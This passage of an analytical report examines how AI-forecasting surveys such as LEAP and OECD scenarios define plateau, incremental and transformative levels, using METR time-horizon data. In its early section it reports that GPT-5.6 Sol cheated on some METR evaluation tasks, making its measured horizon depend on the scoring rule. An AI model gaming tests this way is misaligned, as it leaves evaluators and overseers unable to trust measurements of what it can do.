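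The case for a plateau is stronger in work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from METR's November update. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results resemble the OECD's "Narrow Tool" variant, but a single round of tests can only show that systems are weak at a task, not that they have stopped improving. To establish a plateau in judgement, researchers would have to repeat the tests on later systems.

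A new floor based on task horizons would also need better tests than METR had for most of 2026. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. When a system can already do almost all the tasks, its successors can't score much higher, so real progress looks like a plateau.

Cheating adds further uncertainty. Metavert reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks in June 2026. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. With a 12-hour baseline and a 24-hour ceiling, the scoring rule alone would determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol was still on the plateau. METR's November update added much longer tasks,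 which should help with the first problem but not with cheating.

### The dispute over LEAP's "slow" scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, LEAP, has no plateau among its answers. Its lowest scenario is "slow progress", in which AI is a capable assistant by the end of 2030. Besides the software jobs and household robots already described, Murphy and colleagues include the following abilities:

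- AI writes literature reviews on almost any topic at the level of a capable doctoral student, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way, and scientific breakthroughs still come from people.
- It can resolve most complaints to a company's customer service team.
- It writes respectable short stories, though its novels need heavy rewriting, and it makes three-minute songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's releases.
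- It matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and it can plan and book a week's family holiday.
- No self-driving car can yet go everywhere that a human driver can.

In the first edition of their report, Murphy and colleagues summarised this scenario as a "plateau at close-to-current levels". Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the scenario does not describe a plateau. She reads it as describing AI that has reached or nearly reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human abilities in all areas. She thought that offering this as the slowest option could make respondents treat large gains as the minimum. She proposed a lowest scenario in which progress more or less stagnates until 2031, or in which AI makes only modest, incremental gains.

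In a comment on a post by titotal, Bouchard supported her objection with forecasts about household robots. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, a year and a half after LEAP's target date. A Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots expected a general-purpose household humanoid around 2035. Bouchard herself put the chance of AI reaching the abilities in the "slow" scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000.

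The robot comparison is weaker than it looks because the two sources describe different robots. The Metaculus question requires a reliable, general robot and, as Bouchard acknowledges, sets conditions that LEAP's text does not. LEAP's robot may be slower than a person, may need occasional help and only has to work in some modern homes. A forecaster could expect LEAP's robot in 2030 and Metaculus's in 2032 without contradiction. But Bouchard only needs to show that the "slow" scenario contains contested predictions, and the forecasts support that.

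Connacher Murphy, the survey's lead author, replied that respondents choose whichever scenario matches reality best, so "slow" also covers anything slower. He said the question was not meant to explore the extremes, and that other LEAP questions allow for very little progress. He added that a longer list of scenarios would tire respondents and make their answers worse. Some people, he reported, had the opposite complaint from Bouchard's and thought AI had already achieved the "slow" scenario.

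Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, also defended the question. He thought most of the abilities in the "slow" scenario were close to what AI could already do in 2025. He pointed out that experts gave "slow" only 28%, which suggests that most of them did not consider it very demanding. He conceded that the question could have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

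Bouchard answered that the 28% can't settle the matter. If 95% had chosen "slow", someone could equally have argued that respondents had seen through the wording. The only way to find out is to give different versions of the question to different groups and compare the answers. Her concern has some precedent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for one milestone was 2047 when the question referred to automating "tasks" and 2116 when it referred to automating "occupations".

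Murphy's point about the best match means that respondents always have an answer, but people with different expectations can give the same one. Someone who expects AI to stand still and someone who expects it to acquire every ability in the "slow" scenario both choose "slow". Either Tereick's extra option or Bouchard's near-stagnation scenario would separate them. Bouchard's scenario would also give respondents something more concrete to picture, but they would have to decide where modest gains end and "slow" begins.

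Much of the disagreement is about AI in 2025 rather than in 2030. Toby Crisford, another participant in the discussion, found it "crazy" to say that AI had already reached the "slow" scenario. He suggested defining the lowest level as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately what AI can do now. Murphy said his team had tested versions of the question with a section on current abilities, but that these made the survey longer.

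Measurements would settle only part of this argument, because two well-informed people could still disagree about whether a 12-hour horizon meets LEAP's requirement that AI handle half of all 8-hour freelance software jobs. One could argue that it does, since METR says its task lengths resemble the time a new hire or freelance contractor would need. But METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and a computer checks the results. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* notes that project maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a well-known software benchmark.

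### Fixed and moving baselines

LEAP repeats its surveys over several years, so its designers have to decide whether "today" keeps its original date or moves forward with each wave. The choice can change which scenario a forecaster picks even when their expectations stay the same.

Suppose a plateau means that the software horizon at the end of 2030 is no more than double its baseline value, and a forecaster expects it to be 20 hours. With a baseline of October 2025, the ceiling is about 4.6 hours, so the forecaster is predicting no plateau. With a baseline of February 2026, the ceiling is 24 hours, and the same forecast counts as a plateau. If every panelist made this forecast in both waves, the probability of a plateau would jump between them, and a newspaper might report that experts had lost faith in AI even though their forecasts had not changed.

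A fixed baseline prevents this because the levels mean the same thing in every wave. But once AI has passed the lowest level's ceiling, that level becomes almost useless, since only a fall in capability could bring it about. Forecasters who think progress is about to stop must then choose a higher level, where their forecasts are grouped with those of people who expect something else.

Moving the baseline lets organisers keep asking whether progress will stop now. This suits a one-off survey, or a government that wants to know whether its current rules will last. But a series of surveys with a moving baseline can't show whether experts' expectations for 2030 have changed unless the organisers also ask for a number that doesn't depend on the baseline.

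A repeated survey can get both benefits by using the same absolute levels in every wave and adding one question relative to current systems. The levels could be horizons of under 5 hours, 5 to 50 hours, and so on. For the added question, the organisers would state the horizon of the best current systems and ask for the probability that the horizon at the target date will be no more than double that. The fixed levels would show how expectations for 2030 change, and the added question would show how likely respondents think a plateau is.

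LEAP's scenarios are mostly fixed already, because they describe abilities in 2030 and compare cost and reliability with those of professionals in 2025. The weak point is the question that will settle the outcome, because it gives no starting date for measuring progress. In December 2030, the panel will choose the scenario that best matches "the level of AI capabilities progress to date". Some panelists might judge the level of AI against the descriptions, while others might judge how much it has progressed since 2025, or over only the last year or two.

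A fixed baseline also requires that researchers can retest the old systems. When METR enlarged its task collection, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. If nobody had been able to rerun GPT-5, researchers would have had to compare its old value of 138 minutes with new values from different tests. The organisers should therefore name the systems that define the baseline and arrange continued access to them, or at least test them on each new task collection while they are still available.

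### Whether capability can fall

The best AI system that people can use may become less capable over time. Most descriptions of a plateau assume this can't happen, since knowledge of how to build a system rarely vanishes, but a company could withdraw its strongest model because it was unsafe, unprofitable or illegal. Similarly, the top speed of passenger flight fell by more than half in 2003, when Concorde, which flew at about twice the speed of sound, was retired.

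Under LEAP's rule, a withdrawn model might still count if the company kept a copy, but a rise in cost could disqualify a capability even if the model stayed the same. In the earlier example, the limit was $480 of computing for 8 hours of work. If a chip shortage raised a system's computing cost from $400 to $600, the capability would no longer count.

The public and private frontiers can also move in opposite directions. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had not released the internal models behind its recent acceleration. If governments banned the release of such models and companies withdrew some older ones, the AI available to the public would become less capable while the AI inside laboratories continued to improve.

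A set of scenarios can handle all of this by giving its lowest level no lower bound. For example, "no more than double the 2025 horizon" includes a world in which the best systems can do less than they could in 2025, while "the best systems can do roughly what they could in 2025" excludes it. The definition should also specify whether it refers to the best system available to the public at the target date, the best one in existence, or the best that anyone has ever demonstrated, which is the only one of the three that can never fall. A planner who worries about sudden withdrawals could add a separate level for decline, but for most forecasts its probability would be too small to justify a longer list.

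## Dividing the middle: incremental and substantial advance

Most forecasters expect AI in 2030 to fall between a plateau and transformative advance, so how a scenario set divides this range strongly affects their answers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like LEAP's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% probability. A higher threshold between slow and moderate would have lowered that figure, even with no change in what the economists expected.

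A scenario writer can draw the line between incremental and substantial advance in four main ways: at a break from the trend, at a boundary between equal slices of an existing forecast, at the point where a decision would change, or between sets of concrete example tasks.

### A break from the trend

GO-Science groups its 2026 scenarios by whether progress has slowed, followed current trends or accelerated sharply. The OECD set also gives each scenario a growth rule.

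In "Progress Continues", AI progress from 2025 to 2030 is as remarkable as it was from 2020 to 2025. AI can learn on the job to some extent, and robots handle some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses. In "Progress Slows", AI still struggles to learn new skills after its release, and robots mostly stay in controlled settings. Hobbs and colleagues compare continued progress to Moore's law, under which computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades. They compare slowing progress to the search for antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer after the 1960s because researchers had already found the easy ones.

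The growth rules are about the task horizon. If progress continues, the horizon keeps doubling at its recent rate. Starting from H₀ and doubling every d months, it reaches the following value after m months:

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. With a first doubling of 7 months, the next ones take 9.1, 11.8, 15.4 and 20 months. In general, the number of months that n doublings take is:

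d × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3² + … + 1.3^(n−1)) = d × (1.3^n − 1) / 0.3

Setting this equal to m and solving for n gives the number of doublings:

n = log₁.₃(1 + 0.3m/d)

The horizon is then H₀ × 2^n.

The time horizon for software tasks starts at 137 minutes. If progress continues, it doubles every 7 months, or 8 times in the 56 months from October 2025 to June 2030, and reaches 584 hours, or 24.4 days of 24 hours. If progress slows, it doubles about 4.7 times and reaches 58 hours, or 2.4 days. Rounded down, these match the 24 days and 2 days in the OECD paper. Starting from 2 hours and using 57 months gives similar results, 565 and 52 hours.

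The same calculation doesn't reproduce every figure in the paper. For navigating websites, it gives about 4 days if progress continues, but Hobbs and colleagues list 14. They may have started from an earlier date for some kinds of task.

| Kind of task | "Progress Slows", mid-2030 | "Progress Continues", mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral-level science questions | Over 1 month | 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 17 days | Over 1 month |
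| Software engineering | 2 days | 24 days |
| Autonomous driving | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Using a computer | 3 hours | Over 1 month |
| Navigating websites | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Simulated robotics | 1 hour | 2 days |

Science questions can't distinguish the two scenarios. Under the rules, both are above one month, the point at which Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating, so the lower figure for the faster scenario is probably a mistake. The scenarios are only 14 hours apart in driving but differ by a factor of more than 200 in computer use.

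The size of the slowdown is also a matter of choice. Hobbs and colleagues do not explain why they chose 30%, and other values would give quite different horizons for software:

| Each doubling takes longer than the last by | Doublings in 56 months | Horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 584 hours |
| 10% | 6.2 | 164 hours |
| 20% | 5.2 | 86 hours |
| 30% | 4.7 | 58 hours |
| 50% | 4.0 | 36 hours |

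A set meant for forecasting also needs a boundary between the scenarios, but the two OECD rules give only a typical value for each. If the horizon turned out to be 200 hours, a judge would have to decide whether that was closer to 58 or to 584. Because horizons grow by multiplication, the natural midpoint is the same number of doublings from each value, at about 184 hours. To reach it, the horizon would have to double every 8.8 months on average, compared with 7 months if progress continues and an average of 12 if it slows.

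### Working days and 24-hour days

Most people would take "a task of 2 days" to mean two working days, or 16 hours. The OECD's 58 hours is more than seven working days, and its 584 hours is 73 working days, or nearly 15 weeks of full-time work. The one-month limit has the same problem, because Hobbs and colleagues set it at 43,830 minutes. That is a month of work around the clock, or more than 18 working weeks.

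This makes the numbers more demanding than the description beside them, which refers to tasks that take a person roughly a month. At 40 hours a week, a person works about 173 hours in a month. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 173 hours in mid-2029, a year before it reached 584.

The misreading can change a forecast. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was 16 hours or more. A forecaster who read "2 days" as 16 hours would conclude that AI had already reached the mid-2030 level of "Progress Slows", four years early. With the intended 58 hours, the estimate doesn't show whether AI has reached that level. Stating the boundary in hours avoids this misreading.

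### Which trend, on which measure

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the same series of software horizons, depending on the year in which the trend starts:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Fivefold growth in the horizon over a year would be faster than the trend since 2019 but slower than the other two trends. In practice, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 121 minutes in METR's January table, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following February. The horizon therefore doubled about every 115 days, faster than the trends since 2019 and 2023 but slower than the trend since 2024. The comparison is rough because it uses only two systems and METR corrected its method between the two estimates.

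The trend can also change without any new AI system. When METR enlarged its task collection, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Poleg reports a later fit with a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole period, so the difference between the short and long trends has persisted.

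The projection also depends on the starting value. A seven-month doubling time applied to the 12 hours of February 2026 gives about 2,070 hours by mid-2030, or a full working year. That is 3.5 times the OECD figure, which uses the same doubling time but starts only four months earlier.

Measures of capability can disagree about whether progress has changed speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures, fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checking how well each curve predicted the later part. Three of the four showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023: METR's task horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. That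 line rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In these tasks a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch's researchers suggest that developers have not focused recent training on such conditions. But the researchers had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. They also warn that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

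Two measures that both show an acceleration can still classify a later year differently. Epoch AI reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, but cautions that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also finds that the highest score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A steady number of points per year on this index is equivalent to a constant doubling time.

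The highest score on Epoch's index rose from 147.1 to 156.2 in the ten months from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of 9.2 points before rounding. At 14 points a year, the gain would have been 11.3, and the shortfall is well within the uncertainty of the scores. This period therefore counts as continued progress on Epoch's index but as an acceleration on METR's measure, if the trend since 2019 is the standard.

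A trend boundary thus needs a named measure, a fixed set of tests and a stated period. The simplest safeguard is to calculate the boundary once and publish it as a number, such as "184 hours on METR's task collection of January 2026". The label "slower than the trend" then describes where the number came from, and later revisions to the trend don't change a result's level.

### Equal slices of an existing forecast

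Another method bases the boundaries on existing forecasts. Suppose forecasters in an earlier survey gave a 25% chance that the horizon would be below 40 hours at the end of 2030, a 50% chance that it would be below 200 hours and a 75% chance that it would be below 1,000 hours. Boundaries at 40, 200 and 1,000 hours would make four levels, each with a starting probability of 25%.

Dividing the range into equally likely levels spreads the answers across all of them. If nearly everyone put 90% on the same level, the survey results would contain little information about how their views differed. Equally likely levels also make changes of opinion easy to see. If a later panel gave the top two levels 65% instead of 50%, its members would expect more progress than the earlier panel did.

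However, the boundaries depend on whose forecast the writer uses. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study put 39% on "slow", 47% on "moderate" and 14% on "rapid". LEAP's experts, who predicted how the panel would eventually vote, gave 28%, 49% and 23%. A writer who wanted each level to get a third would have to lower the line between slow and moderate for the economists but raise it for LEAP's experts.

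Equal slices are also hard to explain to anyone outside the survey, because 200 hours is just where an earlier group was evenly divided. If AI advances faster than that group expected, most of the probability will soon move into the top level. That level is already very broad, since it includes both a system with a horizon of 1,001 hours and one that surpasses people at everything. If respondents know how the writer chose the slices, some may simply repeat 25% for each.

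The method works best for a follow-up survey on a single numerical measure and is much less suitable for scenarios that governments will use for years.

### Points where a decision would change

For a particular organisation, the most useful boundary is the level of capability at which it would act differently. Suppose a ministry pays outside programmers for jobs that take about a week. It would keep doing so if AI could handle only one-day jobs, but would switch to AI that could reliably complete a 40-hour job. If the boundary is set at 40 hours, the probability of the higher level is also the probability that the ministry will want to switch.

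Working out such a boundary also shows which distinctions make no practical difference. If the ministry would act the same way at 60 hours as at 600, it doesn't need a line between them, even if the two levels seem very different to an AI researcher.

The disadvantage is that organisations act at different levels of AI capability. A cybersecurity agency may need to act when AI can complete a 10-hour attack, while a university may change its courses only when AI can do a month's work. A shared set of scenarios can't have a boundary for each of them. The right boundary can also move when prices or laws change, even if AI stays the same.

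Many decisions depend only partly on capability. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they expected different rates of progress. Two officials could agree that a substantial advance was coming and still disagree about whether to pay for retraining. Karger and colleagues did ask about the effects of retraining and five other policies, but only in general and in the "rapid" scenario. They attached no policy question to the line between their slow and moderate scenarios.

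A forecaster who knows which policy depends on the forecast may also skew it. For example, someone who wants the ministry to keep hiring programmers has a reason to report a low probability for the higher level. Decision points are therefore best for an organisation that commissions its own forecast. In a public set of scenarios, they can help a writer choose between boundaries that are otherwise equally good.

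### Example tasks

LEAP defines its "moderate" scenario by examples, such as AI handling almost all five-day freelance software jobs, rather than by a trend or an earlier forecast. In Karger and colleagues' version, largely autonomous laboratories can also make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that AI can write high-quality novels and manage complex business roles.

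These examples avoid several problems with trends. A five-day job means five days of a person's effort, not five 24-hour days. The definition also stays the same if METR revises its doubling time. Researchers can test the claim by giving an AI system a sample of real jobs and comparing its work with that of professionals.

The names "slow" and "moderate" can mislead, though, because the examples have no fixed relation to the recent pace of progress. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 2025 values, AI would reach five working days, or 40 hours, at a 50% success rate in early 2028 and at 80% in mid-2029. "Almost all" jobs is a stricter test than either, but AI could still pass it before the end of 2030 without any acceleration. Progress in software could therefore slow somewhat and still reach the "moderate" scenario. Karger and colleagues told respondents that reasonable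 people might disagree with the labels.

Examples also leave gaps between scenarios. Suppose an AI system could do nearly every one-day software job but only half of the five-day ones. It would go beyond the slow scenario, which requires only half of the one-day jobs, but fall short of the moderate one. Job length and the share of jobs AI can do both change from one scenario to the next, so there is no obvious midpoint. A writer could close the gap with a rule such as "substantial advance begins when AI can do at least half of all five-day jobs".

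Performance on a well-known example may also stop representing performance on related work. If developers trained their systems specifically on freelance software jobs, AI might pass a test based on those jobs while remaining much weaker at similar work inside companies. A hidden, regularly renewed sample of jobs would make this less likely but cost more to maintain.

For a general survey, example tasks are the clearest way to describe the levels, and a trend calculation can show whether their names are reasonable. The line between the levels should still be a stated number or share, because a judge with only two lists of examples can't tell how to classify a result that falls between them.

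### How many levels to have

Published sets divide progress into two to four levels. The Centre for Future Generations uses only two. Either automated research leads quickly to fully autonomous, general-purpose AI, or progress plateaus and developers turn to narrower systems for particular uses. Two levels are enough for a story about who controls AI, but neither fits a forecast that general-purpose systems will keep improving at a modest pace.

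Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each of their four scenarios, such as one where robots improve more than other kinds of AI. The variants add detail without adding levels, but they bring the total to twelve descriptions, which is a lot for a survey respondent to consider.

Each extra scenario lengthens a survey that includes conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked for economic forecasts for 2030 and 2050, both overall and in each of three scenarios. With five economic quantities, that design requires 40 answers from each person. A fourth scenario would raise this to 50 and a fifth to 60, not counting uncertainty ranges.

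Having too few levels hides disagreement. If a single middle level ran from 5 to 700 hours, someone who expected AI to do a day's work and someone who expected it to do three months' work might both give that level a probability of 80%. A boundary at 184 hours would put their forecasts in different levels.

Measurement uncertainty limits the number of useful levels. The range from the 137 minutes of 2025 to the OECD's one-month limit spans about 8.3 doublings. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned about 2.1 doublings. If later estimates are equally uncertain, the range can be divided into about four levels before a typical interval becomes wider than a level. On METR's older task collection, the interval for the same model spanned 3.5 doublings, which would allow only two levels. Better tests could therefore justify more levels, although long tasks remain especially hard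 to measure.

Two levels between a plateau and transformative advance are reasonable for most surveys. A third is worth adding only if a decision depends on it and the available tests can distinguish it from the levels next to it.

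## Setting the highest level: what counts as transformative

"Transformative" can describe what AI does to society or what AI is able to do, and a system can be transformative in one sense but not the other. A fairly weak system might permanently change a country if its police used it to watch everyone. A legal ban might prevent a system that outperformed every professional from changing much. Anyone who sets the highest level has to choose one of these meanings and then decide how demanding to make it.

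### Transformative by effect

The best-known definition by effect comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its short form says that transformative AI brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer definition, which AI meets if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

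- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

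The description about jobs concerns only what AI is able to do, so researchers could test whether a system meets it before any company had replaced a worker. The other two depend on a transition that people can recognise only once it has happened. Karnofsky accepts that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thinks AI that met the longer one would probably meet the shorter one too.

Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it, perhaps because of all the talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to remove the ambiguity by separating three grades of change:

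| Grade | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area of society, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Most aspects of life, and so much that measures of human progress shift radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

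In all three grades, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The grades differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

Karnofsky's "transformative" matches only the top grade, and forecasts depend heavily on which grade the word refers to. In *Forecasting Research Institute's Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP's experts estimated how AI would rank on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. On average they gave 35% to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and 11% to the level above that. Their average probability of "transformative" AI by 2040 is therefore 70% if the threshold is the level of electricity, but 35% if it is the level of the Industrial Revolution.

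### Why effects make a poor boundary

Defining the top level by AI's effects makes it depend on adoption and policy. AI that could do all office work more cheaply than people might still not transform the economy if governments required a person to sign off on every decision. A reader who saw a low probability for this level couldn't tell whether the forecaster doubted the technology or expected strict laws.

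The effects of a transformative technology also take time to appear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, and note that new general-purpose technologies often raise productivity only after a delay. Someone judging the outcome in December 2030 might see few signs of a transition that was already inevitable, and would find it even harder to tell whether a change was irreversible.

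The highest level could also overlap with a plateau. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that, even without further technical advances, wider use of the AI of their time could irreversibly change policing or warfare, which would make that AI narrowly transformative.

Their own definitions partly avoid these problems because they refer to AI with the *potential* to cause such change, so a system could qualify before anyone used it. But a judge would have to decide what would have happened if people had adopted it, and there is no agreed test for that.

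Leaving effects out of the definition also has a drawback. Karnofsky deliberately included AI that lacks many human abilities but greatly speeds up one important area of science. A definition that requires AI to match people at most tasks would place such a system in a lower level, even if it led to a new kind of weapon or energy source. An official who prepared for drastic change only in the top level would miss that system's effects. Separate questions about effects should therefore cover the lower levels too.

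### Transformative by ability

In the OECD's highest scenario, "Progress Accelerates", AI in 2030 equals or surpasses people on most or all cognitive abilities. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it can do almost any professional task on a computer, however long or complex, much faster than a person and very reliably. It learns on the job and maintains relationships with the people it works with. Robots handle complex tasks in many industries but still mostly lag behind people unless developers built them for the role.

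Hobbs and colleagues add two variants, which go further in different directions. In "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", robots catch up with people as well. In "Superintelligence", AI goes beyond the most capable humans at most or all tasks. The OECD's ability scores show the difference:

| Scenario or variant | Seven mainly cognitive indicators, including vision | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence |
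|---|---|---|
| "Progress Accelerates" | 5 | 4 |
| AGI variant | 5 | 5 |
| Superintelligence variant | Above 5 | 5 |

The scale ends at 5, roughly human level, so anyone who wanted to use superintelligence as a separate level would need to write a description of it.

The scenario's growth rule is less useful than its description. Each doubling of the task horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, so if the first takes d months, n doublings take:

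d × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

This total stays below 10 × d, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the software horizon would therefore become infinite 70 months after October 2025, in August 2031. By mid-2030 it would have doubled about 15 times, to roughly 90,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. For doctoral-level science questions, where the first doubling takes 2.5 months, the horizon would become infinite in late 2027.

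Hobbs and colleagues avoid printing such numbers by giving most horizons as "over 1 month". But "Progress Continues" reaches 24 days for software, a third of a doubling short of a month, and for autonomous driving both scenarios have a horizon of one day. A judge therefore can't tell from the printed horizons where the top level begins, and would have to rely on the description and the ability scores.

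Hobbs and colleagues' evidence against "Progress Accelerates" includes a 2025 trial in which AI coding assistants did not make expert software engineers more productive, though other studies found gains. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic supports the scenario. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of that acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, but considered the figure very uncertain. Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from the public report. Even if METR is right, the company's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, so the speed condition could be met years before the ability condition.

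The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 definition of AGI requires a commercially available AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The definition does not mention speed.

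This definition is precise about cost and breadth, and "commercially available" excludes models that a company keeps to itself. But a footnote in the same article describes AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher human standard but does not mention every occupation. A system could easily meet one of these definitions and fail the other, so a definition needs one authoritative wording.

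The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, someone who held all the median expert's views would put the overall probability at 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050.

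The experts gave a 35% chance of effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by 2040, well above that 20%. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an average and the other combines medians. Still, it suggests some experts expect AI to have enormous effects before it meets this definition of AGI, the possibility Karnofsky wanted his term to include.

### Long lists of requirements

LEAP's "rapid" scenario uses much more vivid examples. A single AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, turn it into an engaging two-hour film, negotiate the contracts and launch the marketing campaigns. Related agents run the publishing company and the film studio with the skill of highly competent chief executives. AI makes albums as good as a Grammy Album of the Year and develops cancer cures for individual patients. In Murphy and colleagues' text, robotaxis are also 99.9% safer than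 human drivers and can go off-road.

If every item on such a list had to be true, each addition would make the scenario less probable, or at best leave its probability unchanged. Suppose a forecaster considers four requirements in turn, and for each estimates the probability that AI meets it by 2030 *if* it has met all the earlier ones:

| Requirement | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Probability that all hold so far |
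|---|---|---|
| No freelance software engineer can outperform AI | 40% | 40% |
| AI can compress years of research into months or less | 70% | 28% |
| AI can write prize-level novels | 60% | 17% |
| Robots can wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world | 25% | 4% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any list of this kind. They already take into account that AI that meets one requirement is more likely to meet the others. Even so, a forecaster who thinks AI has a 40% chance of surpassing every freelance programmer would give the full scenario only 4%. A reader might take this as scepticism about AI in general, when most of the final drop comes from doubts about robots.

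LEAP reduces this problem by asking which scenario is the closest match, so AI could fall short on plumbing and still count as "rapid". The effect on forecasts may be large. LEAP's experts gave "rapid" an average probability of 23% for 2030, slightly more than the 20% implied for AGI by 2039, even though "rapid" includes robots and the AGI definition doesn't. The AGI definition has fewer items, but AI has to meet its standard in every occupation covered.

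Adding items to a definition can also make a scenario more probable. AI counts as transformative if it fits any one of Karnofsky's three descriptions, so a fourth could only raise the probability. If a forecaster gave the three descriptions 10%, 15% and 5%, the probability of at least one would be between 15% and 30%, depending on how much they overlapped. A scenario writer should therefore state whether AI has to meet all the requirements, most of them or any one.

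More requirements don't always make a definition better. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises a definition of general AI used on Metaculus for being both too strict and too lenient. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, but not the ability to work independently for long periods or have new scientific ideas. An AI system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

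### Separating digital from physical work

In the invented forecast above, the three digital requirements have a 17% chance of all being met, and adding the robot requirement reduces that to 4%. A top level limited to digital work would therefore be about four times as probable, without any change in the forecaster's expectations.

The OECD set shows why the choice needs to be explicit. "Digital-Only AI", a variant of "Progress Continues", keeps both physical scores at 2, their level in late 2024, while most other scores rise to 4. But the set has no variant in which AI reaches 5 on every digital ability while the physical scores stay at 2. Such AI would match people on most cognitive abilities, as "Progress Accelerates" requires, but without the rapid progress in robotics that the scenario also describes.

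For a forecast to 2030, there is a good case for defining the top level by digital work and asking about robots separately. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected slower progress in robotics, so a combined level would hide how likely AI is to take over office work. But "transformative" would then have a narrower meaning. Nurses, builders and farm workers could still be doing most of their work themselves, so AI might not meet Karnofsky's test based on the majority of the world's jobs. It could still meet his alternative test based on wages if the work it could do paid well enough. A name such as "human-level digital AI" would make the limit clear.

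### Open and closed top levels

An open top level includes everything above a line, such as "AI at least matches professionals in every non-physical occupation". A closed one also has an upper limit, such as "AI matches professionals but does not greatly surpass them". The open version keeps the set exhaustive, because no future can be too advanced for it. With the closed version, a forecaster who expected superintelligence would have no scenario to choose unless the writer added another level.

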